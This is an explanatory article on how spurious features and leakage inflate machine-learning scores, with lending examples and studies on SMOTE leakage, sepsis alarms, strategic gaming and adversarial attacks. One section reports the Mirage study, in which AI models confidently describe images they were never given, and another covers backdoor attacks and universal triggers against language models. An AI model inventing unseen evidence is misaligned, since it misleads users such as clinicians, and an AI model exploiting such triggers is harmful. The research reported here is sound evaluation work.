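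Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, tested what happens when SMOTE, which creates artificial examples of the rare class, is applied before the data is split into training and test sets. The test used a popular dataset of 7,043 telecom customers, 27% of whom cancelled their contracts. Ten types of model had an average F1 of 0.58 for the customers who left when SMOTE was applied correctly, and 0.84 when it was applied before the split. In the second case, about 36% of the artificial training points lay between test customers and their neighbours. Giving the rare class more weight instead of creating new examples produced no such rise, even when the other steps came in the wrong order. Roy's headline rise of 13.1 points is an average over runs with and without SMOTE, so the rise in the affected runs was twice as large.

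Some of that rise comes from a change in the test set rather than from memorised neighbours. Oversampling before the split makes leavers half of the test set, and F1 goes up with the share of leavers even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that catches 80% of leavers and wrongly flags 27% of other customers has an F1 of 0.63 when 27% leave and 0.77 when half do. Logistic regression in Roy's experiment went from 0.63 to 0.78, so the changed test set may explain nearly all of its gain. It can't explain all of the improvement, because the AUC also rose, and the AUC doesn't depend on the share of leavers.

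In *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance*, Hayat and Magnier (2025) looked for such errors in research on credit card fraud. Many of these studies use the same 284,807 European card payments, of which 492 were fraudulent. In about half of the 20 entries they listed, they found or suspected that the researchers had balanced the data before splitting it. Many descriptions were too vague to tell. Most studies also ignored the order of the payments, although a bank has to detect new fraud using past data.

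They then made the mistake on purpose, applying SMOTE before the split, and a simple neural network caught 99.9% of the fraud in its test set, more than many of the elaborate systems on the list. This shows how easily a flawed test produces such a figure, though it doesn't measure how much any particular study overstated its results. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of research on the method, found eight studies that compared oversampling before the split with oversampling only the training data. All eight found that oversampling before the split inflated scores.

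### One ship on both sides of the split

The audit with the largest fall in test scores concerns two studies that predicted how long ships stay at Brazilian ports, one of them with an R² of 0.829. Pacheco, Martins and colleagues (2026) obtained the published data for *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports*. The 153,331 rows covered only 2,074 ship visits, because each row described one load of cargo and a visit involved 74 loads on average. Every load from a visit had the same length of stay.

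A random split of the rows therefore put most visits on both sides. When Pacheco and colleagues reproduced it, 1,597 of the 1,644 visits in the test set (97%) were also in the training set. They then compared two methods under two splits:

| Method | R² when splitting rows | R² when splitting visits |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest similar to the published one | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Looking up the average stay for the same port, berth and date | 0.995 | About 0 |

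The lookup table, which contains no knowledge of shipping, finds other loads from the same visit and copies their answer. The published model did not have exact dates, so it couldn't do this as well, but it could still identify many visits from the berth, the port and the cargo's route.

Pacheco and colleagues also object to using the berth because ports assign it when the ship moors, so a shipper who wants a forecast before arrival doesn't know it. Even with a proper split, which doesn't remove variables that become known too late, the berth alone gave an R² of 0.32.

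Their own model, trained on 391,460 visits from seven years and tested on 97,866 others, reached about 0.63 without using the berth. This score isn't comparable with 0.82 or 0.20, because the earlier data covered fewer visits and left out stays longer than 202 hours. But it does show that ships' stays are partly predictable, even though the earlier score fell to 0.20. A lender with one row per monthly statement would face the same problem, and should keep all of a borrower's rows together in either the training set or the test set.

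### Withholding the intended input

Removing the input that is supposed to produce a good score is a more direct way to check it. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with AI models that answer questions about images. The researchers wrote 200 questions, such as one about the type of fracture in an X-ray, and sent them without any image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several variants. On average, the models described details of the missing image, without expressing doubt, more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described missing images this way 90% to 100% of the time.

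They then ran four models on six established benchmarks, with and without the images. The models were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Three benchmarks covered medicine and biology, and three covered general subjects, two of them with video. For each pair they calculated

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. On individual benchmarks they kept between 60% and 99%, and the medical benchmarks were the most vulnerable.

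These percentages overstate the problem, partly because they include lucky guesses. On a benchmark of yes/no questions, such as the radiology one, random guessing would score about 50%, which is 71% of the accuracy of a model that scores 70%. Some of the paper's own counts also give lower percentages. Gemini 3 Pro answered 335 of 1,042 microscopy questions (32%) correctly without images, compared with 69% with them. It therefore kept less than half of its accuracy, which conflicts with the paper's statement that every model got more from the text than the images added.

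Asadi and colleagues took a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, which can't process images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its written explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

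The text model was trained on questions from the same benchmark and learned how their wording reveals the answer, whereas the radiologists had to answer from the X-rays. Its score therefore doesn't show that it can diagnose without an image. A hospital that chose software by this score could end up with a product that has never used an X-ray. Splitting the questions randomly into training and test sets wouldn't reveal this problem, because both sets contain the same clues.

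Developers have long tried to find questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model, and tested only GPT-5.1. The model was less accurate on all three benchmarks when it was told to guess. On the benchmark that covers 30 university subjects, it scored higher in 23 subjects when the image was left out without comment, and in five when it was told to guess. The researchers suggest that the model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark only when it behaves as if it had an image. The instruction may instead reduce the effort the model puts into answering. In either case, asking for a guess underestimates how many questions a model can answer from the text.

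They also removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, and scored the models, with images, on the rest:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University subjects (MMMU-Pro) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| Medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
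| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

The models still did well on the university subjects, so they clearly use images there. The microscopy scores are suspiciously low. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on five-option questions, where random guessing would give 20%. The filter keeps only questions where the text had led every model to a wrong answer, so the remaining text is likely to mislead them. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned benchmarks only to compare the models used in the cleaning.

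All of these models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. However, newer versions in the study were generally no safer than older ones, and some described missing images more often.

A lender can run an equivalent test by masking debt, income, their ratio and late payments together and scoring the test set again. If the AUC hardly falls, most of the model's performance comes from other columns, and the lender should find out which.

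### Averages that hide failing groups

*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that models that do better on their original data can also do better on average on data from a new source, such as another hospital, but do worse on a large part of that new data. When researchers test many models on a new source, they usually find that the models that did best on the original data also do best there. This seems reassuring because one would expect the opposite if high scores came from spurious features, but the average can hide the part of the data where the pattern reverses.

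Suppose a new credit model makes 18 more correct decisions than the old one among 900 applicants, but 10 fewer among the other 100. Overall accuracy rises by 0.8 percentage points, so the lender sees an improvement, even though accuracy for the smaller group fell by 10 points.

The MIT researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset and recorded which examples from the new source each model classified correctly. Their algorithm, OODSelect, searches for a group of these examples, of a given size, on which models tend to be less accurate the more accurate they are on the original source. It gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make the correlation between the two accuracies as negative as possible. The final test uses models that were not used in the search. The table shows the largest group in each dataset with a correlation of about −0.3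 or lower.

| Dataset | Examples from the new source | Largest group with a reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Objects in photographs from several collections | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife cameras | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
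| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the new data and −0.60 in the group of 55,000. It stayed positive in random groups of the same size. It was close to zero in groups of the examples that most models got wrong, so OODSelect isn't just collecting difficult or mislabelled images.

MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The experiments support a weaker claim, because a negative correlation means that models that did better on average tended to do worse on these examples, not that the best model was necessarily the worst on them.

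It is also hard to say who is in the groups. One label for conditions of the lining around the lungs applied to 68% of the selected X-rays and 61% of all the new ones. That difference is real but too small for a hospital to use in deciding which patients need a second opinion. Salaudeen and colleagues had no such labels for most datasets, and descriptions from AI models were unreliable. The reversal itself doesn't identify a spurious feature either, though it is what one would expect if the better models relied on one more heavily.

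A lender has an easier task because its loans are already labelled by broker, region and loan type. It can calculate the error separately for each group without training thousands of models, as long as the group contains enough defaults for a reliable estimate.

### A sepsis alarm in hospitals

A model that many US hospitals used performed worse in an outside test than its vendor had reported. Epic Systems, a maker of medical records software, sold the model to warn staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alarm threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the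 patients with sepsis while raising an alarm for 18% of all patients.

Some of the difference may come from how each side defined sepsis and from the mix of patients. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), a later study at the same university, suggests another cause. Fahad Kamran and colleagues analysed 77,582 stays and got almost the same result, an AUC of 0.62, for predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. But doctors often suspect sepsis before then and order blood tests or antibiotics. When the researchers counted only predictions made before any such response, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

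Much of the model's apparent skill therefore came from predictions made after staff had begun to act, when their orders and test results were in the record. The problem resembles that of the rulers in the skin cancer photographs, but neither study of the model established which inputs it relied on. The score was misleading, but the model only probably used a shortcut. A test set of old hospital records, however large, would have hidden the problem unless someone had asked what staff knew at the time of each prediction.

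### When an unexplained predictor is worth keeping

A lender need not delete every column it can't explain. A column with no obvious connection to default may keep predicting it for years, as the length of the employer's name did, and removing it would mean more bad loans in each of those years. Caron's credit ratings offer some support for this. When the test was moved to later years, TabNet's score fell by only 0.015 and XGBoost's by 0.029, so most of what these models had learned about companies still worked.

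Salaudeen and colleagues argue that some harmful correlations, such as those between occupation and gender, exist almost everywhere. This is their reply to the view that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the new data as a whole. A test on ordinary data will never expose these correlations, because they hold for most people in the data. This is a good argument for checking groups separately, but it doesn't show that a variable is useless when it improves predictions in every group.

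Whether to keep a column depends on how likely its link is to last, and the lender can calculate how sure it needs to be. Suppose there is a probability *p* that broker 17's clients still default at 20%, and otherwise they default at 4% like everyone else. The lender should refuse them only if their expected risk is above its cutoff of 15%:

$$0.04 + 0.16\,p > 0.15 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 0.69$$

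A lender that knows the campaign is over can't be close to 69% sure. Ten years of steady results might be enough for the length of the employer's name.

To test whether the column helps, the lender should train one model with it and one without it on the loans up to a given year, compare them on the following year's loans, and repeat this for several years. A gain on one random split is not enough. The most informative years are those with a relevant change, such as a recession or a redesign of the application form. If the column still helps after the form starts offering employers' names from a list, the link probably doesn't depend on how people type.

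The gain from including the column should also appear among new borrowers and in each important group, and the column's value must be known when the lender makes its decision. If the models with and without the column perform almost equally, the lender loses little by dropping it, because other columns already supply most of its information. A very large gain is suspicious, since leaked columns often produce one.

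Even a column that passes needs monitoring, but the lender can miss its failure because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could therefore lend to a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse because of that column alone. With 50 such loans to broker 17's clients, it would expect 10 defaults if the old link still held and 2 if it no longer did.

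## How reliance on spurious features helps attackers

A spurious feature can fail because the world changes, as the broker code did when broker 17's campaign ended, or because people deliberately change the feature. If applicants learn that a lender's model favours certain brokers, they can apply through one of them, which is usually much cheaper than paying off debt.

### What a better score costs

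For the applicant whom the lender refused with a score of 0.98, the log-odds came to 3.9, of which 0.8 was due to the debt-to-income ratio and 2.5 to the broker code. The cutoff is 2.20. Suppose this person earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, so the ratio is 0.5, and the average ratio is 0.3. Reaching the average would mean repaying $8,000. Applying through an ordinary broker might take an hour or two, worth perhaps $50. To compare the two, the lender can divide the effect of each change by its cost:

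$$\text{leverage}_j = \frac{\text{fall in log-odds from changing column } j}{\text{cost of the change}}$$

| Change | Cost | Fall in log-odds | Fall per $1,000 | New score | Real risk of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay debt until the ratio is average | $8,000 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.957 | Lower |
| Apply through an ordinary broker | $50 | 2.5 | 50 | 0.802 | Unchanged |

Per dollar, changing broker lowers the score 500 times as much as repaying debt. It also gets the applicant under the cutoff of 0.9, which repaying $8,000 does not. An applicant who stayed with broker 17 would have to repay just over $17,000 of the $20,000 to get there. These costs are rough, because repaying a debt also reduces what the applicant owes. But even if the true cost of repaying were a tenth as high, changing broker would still lower the score 50 times as much per dollar.

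This applicant's switch corrects a mistake without harming the lender, since the campaign is over and the finances alone give a score of 0.80. The lender loses money when a spurious feature makes bad applicants look safe. Suppose broker 8 used to serve employees of a company that guaranteed their loans. The guarantee has ended, but the broker's code still lowers the log-odds by 2.5. An applicant whose finances add up to 4.0 has a score of 0.98, and the lender is right to refuse. If the same person applies through broker 8, the total falls to 1.5 and the score to 0.82, so the lender grants the loan even though the person is as likely to default as before. Broker 8 sees many of the lender's decisions, so it may notice the pattern long before any single applicant does.

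How easily applicants can change a feature also matters when the feature is a stable predictor that nobody can explain, such as the length of the employer's name. The length predicted default for ten years, but in those years no applicant had a reason to type the name differently. Applicants can easily abbreviate the name, so the ten-year record is weak evidence that its length will still predict default once applicants know that the length matters.

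### Gaming and improvement

Research on strategic classification studies how people respond to a decision rule they know something about. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

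Hardt and colleagues describe the situation as a game. One player publishes a rule *f* that accepts (+1) or refuses (−1), and the other can then change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so a refused person makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The resulting decision is

$$f(\Delta(x)) = \max_{y:\ c(x,y) < 2} f(y)$$

where Δ(*x*) stands for the features after the change. In other words, people get the best decision within their reach. If everyone can cheaply reach every broker, a rule based only on the broker gives everyone the same decision, however well the broker used to predict default. A costlier feature can still be useful if the first player raises the bar. A school that expects parents to buy up to 50 extra books can demand 50 more.

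Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that finds a nearly optimal rule for some kinds of cost. They tested it on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using assumed costs for the spammers. It beat a standard classifier even when those assumptions were substantially wrong and there was little gaming.

Their game scores the rule by the person's original features, so it treats every change as gaming. That is wrong for an applicant who repays debt and becomes a safer borrower. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two by what happens to the outcome *Y*, which for the lender is repayment:

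$$I(f) = E[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - E[Y]$$

They say the rule encourages improvement if *I*(*f*) is positive and gaming otherwise. (Taken literally, this means a rule that nobody responds to encourages gaming.) In their example, a software company favours job applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better programmers, the rule improves the applicants. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, extra contributions raise applicants' scores without making them more skilled. The company's past data may look the same in both cases.

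It would be convenient if a rule encouraged gaming whenever it used a feature that doesn't cause the outcome, but Miller and colleagues give a counterexample. A feature *X* causes the outcome *Y*, the outcome causes a second feature *Z*, and the rule rewards only *Z*. A person who changes *X* by *a* and *Z* by *b* pays

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(C_{11}a^2 + 2C_{12}ab + C_{22}b^2\right)$$

With *C*₁₁ = 2, *C*₁₂ = −1 and *C*₂₂ = 1, the negative middle term makes it easier to change both features together. The best response is to raise *X* by 1 and *Z* by 2, so the average outcome also improves by 1. In lending, a certificate from a budgeting course might work this way, whereas the broker code has no such connection to good habits. The certificate itself doesn't prevent defaults, but if taking the course is easier than forging the certificate, people who want the certificate will learn to budget.

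Miller and colleagues also prove that designing a rule that encourages improvement is at least as hard as working out which variables cause which. A lender that wants applicants to become safer therefore has to work out what causes repayment, even if it fits a better predictor. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) uses people's responses to help identify those causes. If many applicants move to broker 8 and still default at their old rate, the lender learns that the broker doesn't affect repayment, but only after making bad loans.

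Knowing which features cause an outcome can make a rule more reliable after people respond to it. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) consider a bank whose data include income, which affects repayment, and education, which doesn't affect repayment but shares a hidden cause with it. They prove that under certain conditions a rule that uses only causal features makes no errors once people have adapted. Suppose borrowers with a debt ratio below 0.2 always repay, those above 0.6 always default, and those in between repay or default depending on their job security, which the bank can't see. The bank accepts only ratios below 0.2. If everyone in the middle group can afford to reduce their debt that far, they do so and then repay.

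Those conditions are demanding, since no real cutoff is perfectly safe and many applicants can't afford to repay enough. Góis and colleagues show that when the conditions fail, the bank faces a trade-off. Leaving out the spurious features loses information, while keeping them causes errors after people adapt, and either loss can be larger. They tested this only on synthetic data.

Applicants can game causal features as well as spurious ones, so sorting features into these two groups is not enough to predict gaming. For example, an applicant can lower their debt-to-income ratio for a week by postponing a car loan until after the decision. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) therefore drops the fixed division between the two groups. In its model, a change brings real improvement with some probability, and the decision rule in use affects which changes count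 as manipulation.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) tested a rule designed to anticipate gaming, with participants who could earn money by gaming it. An early version of the paper circulated in 2020 as *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, and the *American Economic Review* published the final one. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps that calculate a credit score from how people use their phones. At the time of the experiment, an estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding.

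Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid rewards instead. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level. In some weeks, participants received a fixed payment whatever they did. In others, the app rewarded a single behaviour, for example with 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to measure how easily people could change each behaviour. Finally, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if its formula classified them, based on their phone use, as having a high income or some other trait. The researchers randomly chose which participants saw the formula.

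They assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour grows with the square of the change. If a rule pays β cents per action and the cost is ½*c* times the squared change, the most profitable change is β/*c*. This is again a comparison of reward with cost, and the estimated costs varied enormously:

| Behaviour | Estimated *c* | Extra actions per week if each earns 1 cent |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a text | 0.035 | 29 |
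| Calling someone | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Receiving a call | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Receiving texts from one more person | 6.04 | 0.2 |

The last column is calculated from the formula and is only a guide. A direct estimate for sent texts was about an extra 25 per cent of reward, with a standard error of 16.

In ordinary weeks, people with high incomes made more calls and sent fewer texts. A rule fitted with LASSO, a standard linear regression method that keeps only a few variables, therefore paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The adjusted rule used weights chosen to predict well after people had responded to it. It lowered the payment for calls by 13%, to 0.542 cents, and the deduction for sent texts by 73%, to 0.107 cents. It also deducted 0.121 cents for each text sent or received in the evening, because the number of evening texts was harder to change.

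Participants who saw the standard formula for income made about 14 more calls and sent about 18 fewer texts a week, though both differences could be due to chance. Those who didn't see it tended to make fewer calls and send more texts. Across all the traits, 75% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they didn't.

The next table gives the October 2025 manuscript's results for all traits together. The error is how far, in US dollars, a person's payment was from what their actual trait would have earned.

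| Situation | Standard rule | Adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks without these rewards | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Rewards, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Rewards, formula shown | 4.64 | 4.13 |

The adjusted formula was slightly less accurate than the standard one on ordinary behaviour, but its error was 11% lower when people knew the formula being used (*p* = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Showing people the standard formula raised the error by 23%, while switching to the adjusted formula and showing them that one raised it by about 9%.

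Much of the benefit came from allowing for differences in how easily people could game the rule. If everyone sent 20 fewer texts, changing the rule's constant term would correct for it. But participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. A low number of texts could then indicate either a high income or a talent for gaming, so the text count became less informative.

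The experiment has limits as evidence about lending. Making more calls doesn't change someone's income or intelligence, so participants could only game the rule, not improve the traits it predicted. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in either trait. The rules used at most three variables, and participants who saw the formula also had a calculator that showed what they would earn, which is far more help than a borrower normally gets.

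Secrecy worked well over these few weeks, since the standard rule's error hardly rose while the formula was hidden, but it may not work for long. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a man who studied an app lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in a day and vanished. The report doesn't establish whether the lender's model relied on spurious features.

Many companies regularly retrain their models, hoping to stay ahead of people who game them. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three behaviours, where the most predictive was also the easiest to change. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Retraining on the new behaviour reduced the error in use to about 1,500, but the next round raised it to about 4,200 again. When the model rewarded the easy behaviour, people changed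 it and it stopped predicting well, so retraining removed most of its weight. People then had no reason to change the behaviour, so it predicted well again and the next retraining restored its weight. The cycle was still continuing after 1,000 rounds, though every model had looked good on its own training data. A rule adjusted for gaming had an error of 6.9 in use. The researchers chose the simulation's numbers to make gaming very damaging, and in other settings repeated retraining can settle on a stable model.

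A lender without such an experiment could start from rough guesses about the cost of changing each behaviour. The researchers asked 171 people, including academics and online workers, how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs. Even so, in simulations, a rule based on these answers did substantially better than LASSO for income and about the same for intelligence.

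### Adversarial examples and triggers that nobody planted

In image recognition, the usual measure of an attacker's cost is how much the picture has to change. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues used this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) to explain why tiny alterations can fool a network. With labels *y* of +1 or −1, a feature *g*(*x*) is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if it still does after the worst alteration δ of size at most ε:

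$$\text{useful: } E[y\,g(x)] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\,g(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" argues that images contain many features that are useful but not robust. A network learns them because they improve its predictions, and an attacker can reverse them with changes too small for a person to see. The broker code is also such a feature if ε, the limit on the attacker's changes, is a budget of $50 instead of an amount of colour.

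To test the argument, they slightly altered training images so that a network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, far more than by guessing, so the alterations must have contained real patterns of the classes. This doesn't explain every adversarial example. Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) with alterations that fooled a network but were of little use for training a new one to classify ordinary images.

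Both adversarial examples and the sufficient pixel subsets found by Carter and colleagues can involve patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify altered images correctly, but the adversarially trained network that Carter and colleagues tested still overinterpreted. The training protects against small changes to pixels, whereas masking tests what the network does when most of the picture is missing. Similarly, a lender could train its model to ignore small errors in reported income, but if the model relied on which broker submitted the application, an applicant could still fool it by switching brokers.

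In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training examples that teach the model to react to a particular signal, and the model behaves normally until that signal appears. A spurious feature can have the same effect without any tampering. For example, networks classified bird feeders as hummingbirds.

Eric Wallace and colleagues found such triggers in language models (*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, 2019). One of their tests used SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MNLI. For pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, adding a single word to the second sentence reduced a model's accuracy from 90% to under 1%. Effective words included "nobody", which was already associated with contradictions in the training data. The association arose unintentionally, because the people who wrote the sentences found negation an easy way to contradict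 something.

Searching for tampered records will not find triggers like these. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without assumptions about the data, planted triggers can't be told apart from natural features. Natural triggers may be the greater worry for a business, because fraudsters can use them without touching the training data. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) considers a bank's training data very hard for fraudsters to corrupt, because they usually have no access to it and would need an enormous number of payments to influence it.

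### What fraudsters know and can change

A thief with a stolen card is in a different position from the attacker that research often assumes, who knows the model and can slightly change any part of the input. According to Lunghi and colleagues, fraud detection usually relies on aggregated features, which combine many payments to describe a customer's habits. A thief can choose the amount of the next payment, within limits, but can't erase the customer's earlier ones and may not know what they were. Testing how the bank reacts is also risky, since the bank may block a card after a suspicious payment. The model may change as well, because banks keep updating it to follow customers' habits.

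Suppose a bank divides each payment by the customer's average payment over the past three months. This ratio has a clear meaning, since a payment of ten times the usual amount deserves attention. It is also harder to manipulate than the raw amount, because a thief controls only the numerator. The type of shop might be a spurious feature. If the model treats payments at one type of shop as safe because past frauds rarely involved it, a thief can exploit this without knowing anything about the customer.

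Even when a bank uses engineered features, thieves can try to imitate normal behaviour, and they can do so better if they know which features it uses. Features that people can't understand add another risk. Lunghi and colleagues point out that attackers could alter highly predictive but brittle features without anyone noticing. An investigator would question a payment of ten times the usual amount, but would probably see nothing odd in the type of shop.

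They also warn that making a model robust usually lowers its accuracy, which is a waste if nobody attacks it. Many firms seem to agree. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collected surveys in which practitioners gave attacks on their models a low priority. It argues that, in practice, attackers mostly guess or follow simple rules of thumb instead of using gradients to calculate exactly how to change each part of an input. It adds that they can often reach their goal without considering the model at all. The head of AI at the security company Sophos similarly said that calculating the best alteration is cheap, but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common is expensive.

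Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on the subject from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 63% dealt with images, so they provide little evidence about the decision trees that many banks use for tabular data. The researchers also stress that a model is only one part of a larger system. Other parts may filter the input before the model receives it, people may check the output, and users may see the result late or never, which makes it hard for an attacker to learn from it.

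For many firms, it therefore makes sense to protect the whole system before trying to make the model robust. A lender could check incomes against payroll records, limit repeated applications and have staff investigate a sudden rise in applications from one broker. Each of these measures makes attacks harder, whatever the model has learned. The evidence for this order is incomplete, however, because it comes largely from attacks that companies noticed, and a successful attack may look like an ordinary bad loan.

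The argument about simple attackers also makes spurious features more of a concern. Calculating an invisible change to thousands of pixels takes expertise, but anyone can hear from a friend that applications through broker 8 tend to succeed. Checking documents wouldn't stop an applicant who acts on this tip, since everything on the form is true. As long as the model gives the broker code so much weight, the lender is protected only if few people find out.

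## Ways to make models rely on the intended variables

A lender that finds its model relying on the broker code can change the data, restrict the form of the model, train it differently or repair it after training. Most of these remedies work only if someone has identified the spurious feature, and many also need past cases in which relying on that feature would give the wrong prediction.

### Changing the data

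The easiest remedy is to delete every column whose value the lender won't have when it decides. To do this, the lender must know when staff or software fill in each column. If the database records the time of every change, the lender can rebuild each old application as it stood on the day of the decision, and the column of collections calls would be empty on every row. If the database keeps only the latest values, someone has to ask the people who enter them when they do so. This check won't remove the broker code, because the lender already has it when it decides.

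The lender can also collect cases where the spurious and intended variables disagree, such as loans from broker 17 without a payment holiday. It must know which two variables to separate and must accept some applicants the model would refuse.

Making up such cases is cheaper, but it works less well for loans than for images. Suppose the lender copies every old loan once for each broker, changing only the code and keeping the outcome. The code is then unrelated to default. But 56 of the 1,000 comparable borrowers in the old data defaulted, so the model gives everyone a risk of 5.6%, as if the lender had deleted the column. The right figure for new applicants is 4%. To get it, the lender must also leave out the campaign's loans or add the payment holiday as a column.

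*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tests counterfactual knowledge distillation on image classifiers. An image generator alters each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher, normally a human expert, then judges whether the true class has changed too. If only a watermark has changed, the picture keeps its old label and is added to the training data as a counterexample to the shortcut. Nobody has to identify the watermark beforehand, but the teacher must be able to label any altered picture correctly. A loan officer couldn't do the same for loan applications, because nobody can tell from an altered application whether the borrower would have repaid.

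### Why deleting a column may not be enough

If the lender simply deletes the broker code, other columns may stand in for it. Suppose 90% of broker 17's clients live in one district, where only 3% of other borrowers live, and the district itself has no effect on default. Of the 1,000 comparable borrowers, 100 came from broker 17, so the district contains 90 of its clients and 27 other people. Their combined default rate in the old data is

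$$\frac{90 \times 0.20 + 27 \times 0.04}{117} = 16.3\%$$

This is above the 15% cutoff, so a model without the broker code refuses everyone in the district. Removing the code makes the outcome worse for the 27 people who never dealt with broker 17.

The lender can look for stand-ins by training a second model to predict the deleted column from the remaining ones. If a flexible model can't predict it, the remaining columns probably can't replace it. If it can, the lender should check whether the credit model still gives broker 17's old clients higher scores than other borrowers with the same finances.

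Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor described a better approach for characteristics such as race in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). The developer keeps the unwanted column during training and gives everyone the same value for it when making predictions. With the broker code present, the credit model can attribute the extra defaults to the broker, so the district gets no weight. If the lender scores every applicant as a client of an ordinary broker, they all get 4%. The approach fails if the model splits the effect between the two columns, as many models do when columns are strongly correlated. It also requires the lender to know which column to neutralise.

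### Restricting the model to features that experts understand

A developer can limit a model's inputs to columns that experts consider meaningful. This doesn't require identifying any particular spurious feature, but it does require experts who know which variables should matter.

Alexandra Zytek said that her team retrained the child-welfare model discussed earlier using only features that met their definitions of interpretability, and that "the performance decrease was almost negligible", but she gave no figure (Zewe, 2022, *Building explainability into the components of machine-learning models*). Results for predicting reoffending are similar. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) reports that the best interpretable models came within 0.4% to 1.5% of the best black-box models on data from Kentucky. This comparison concerns the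 form of the model as well as its inputs.

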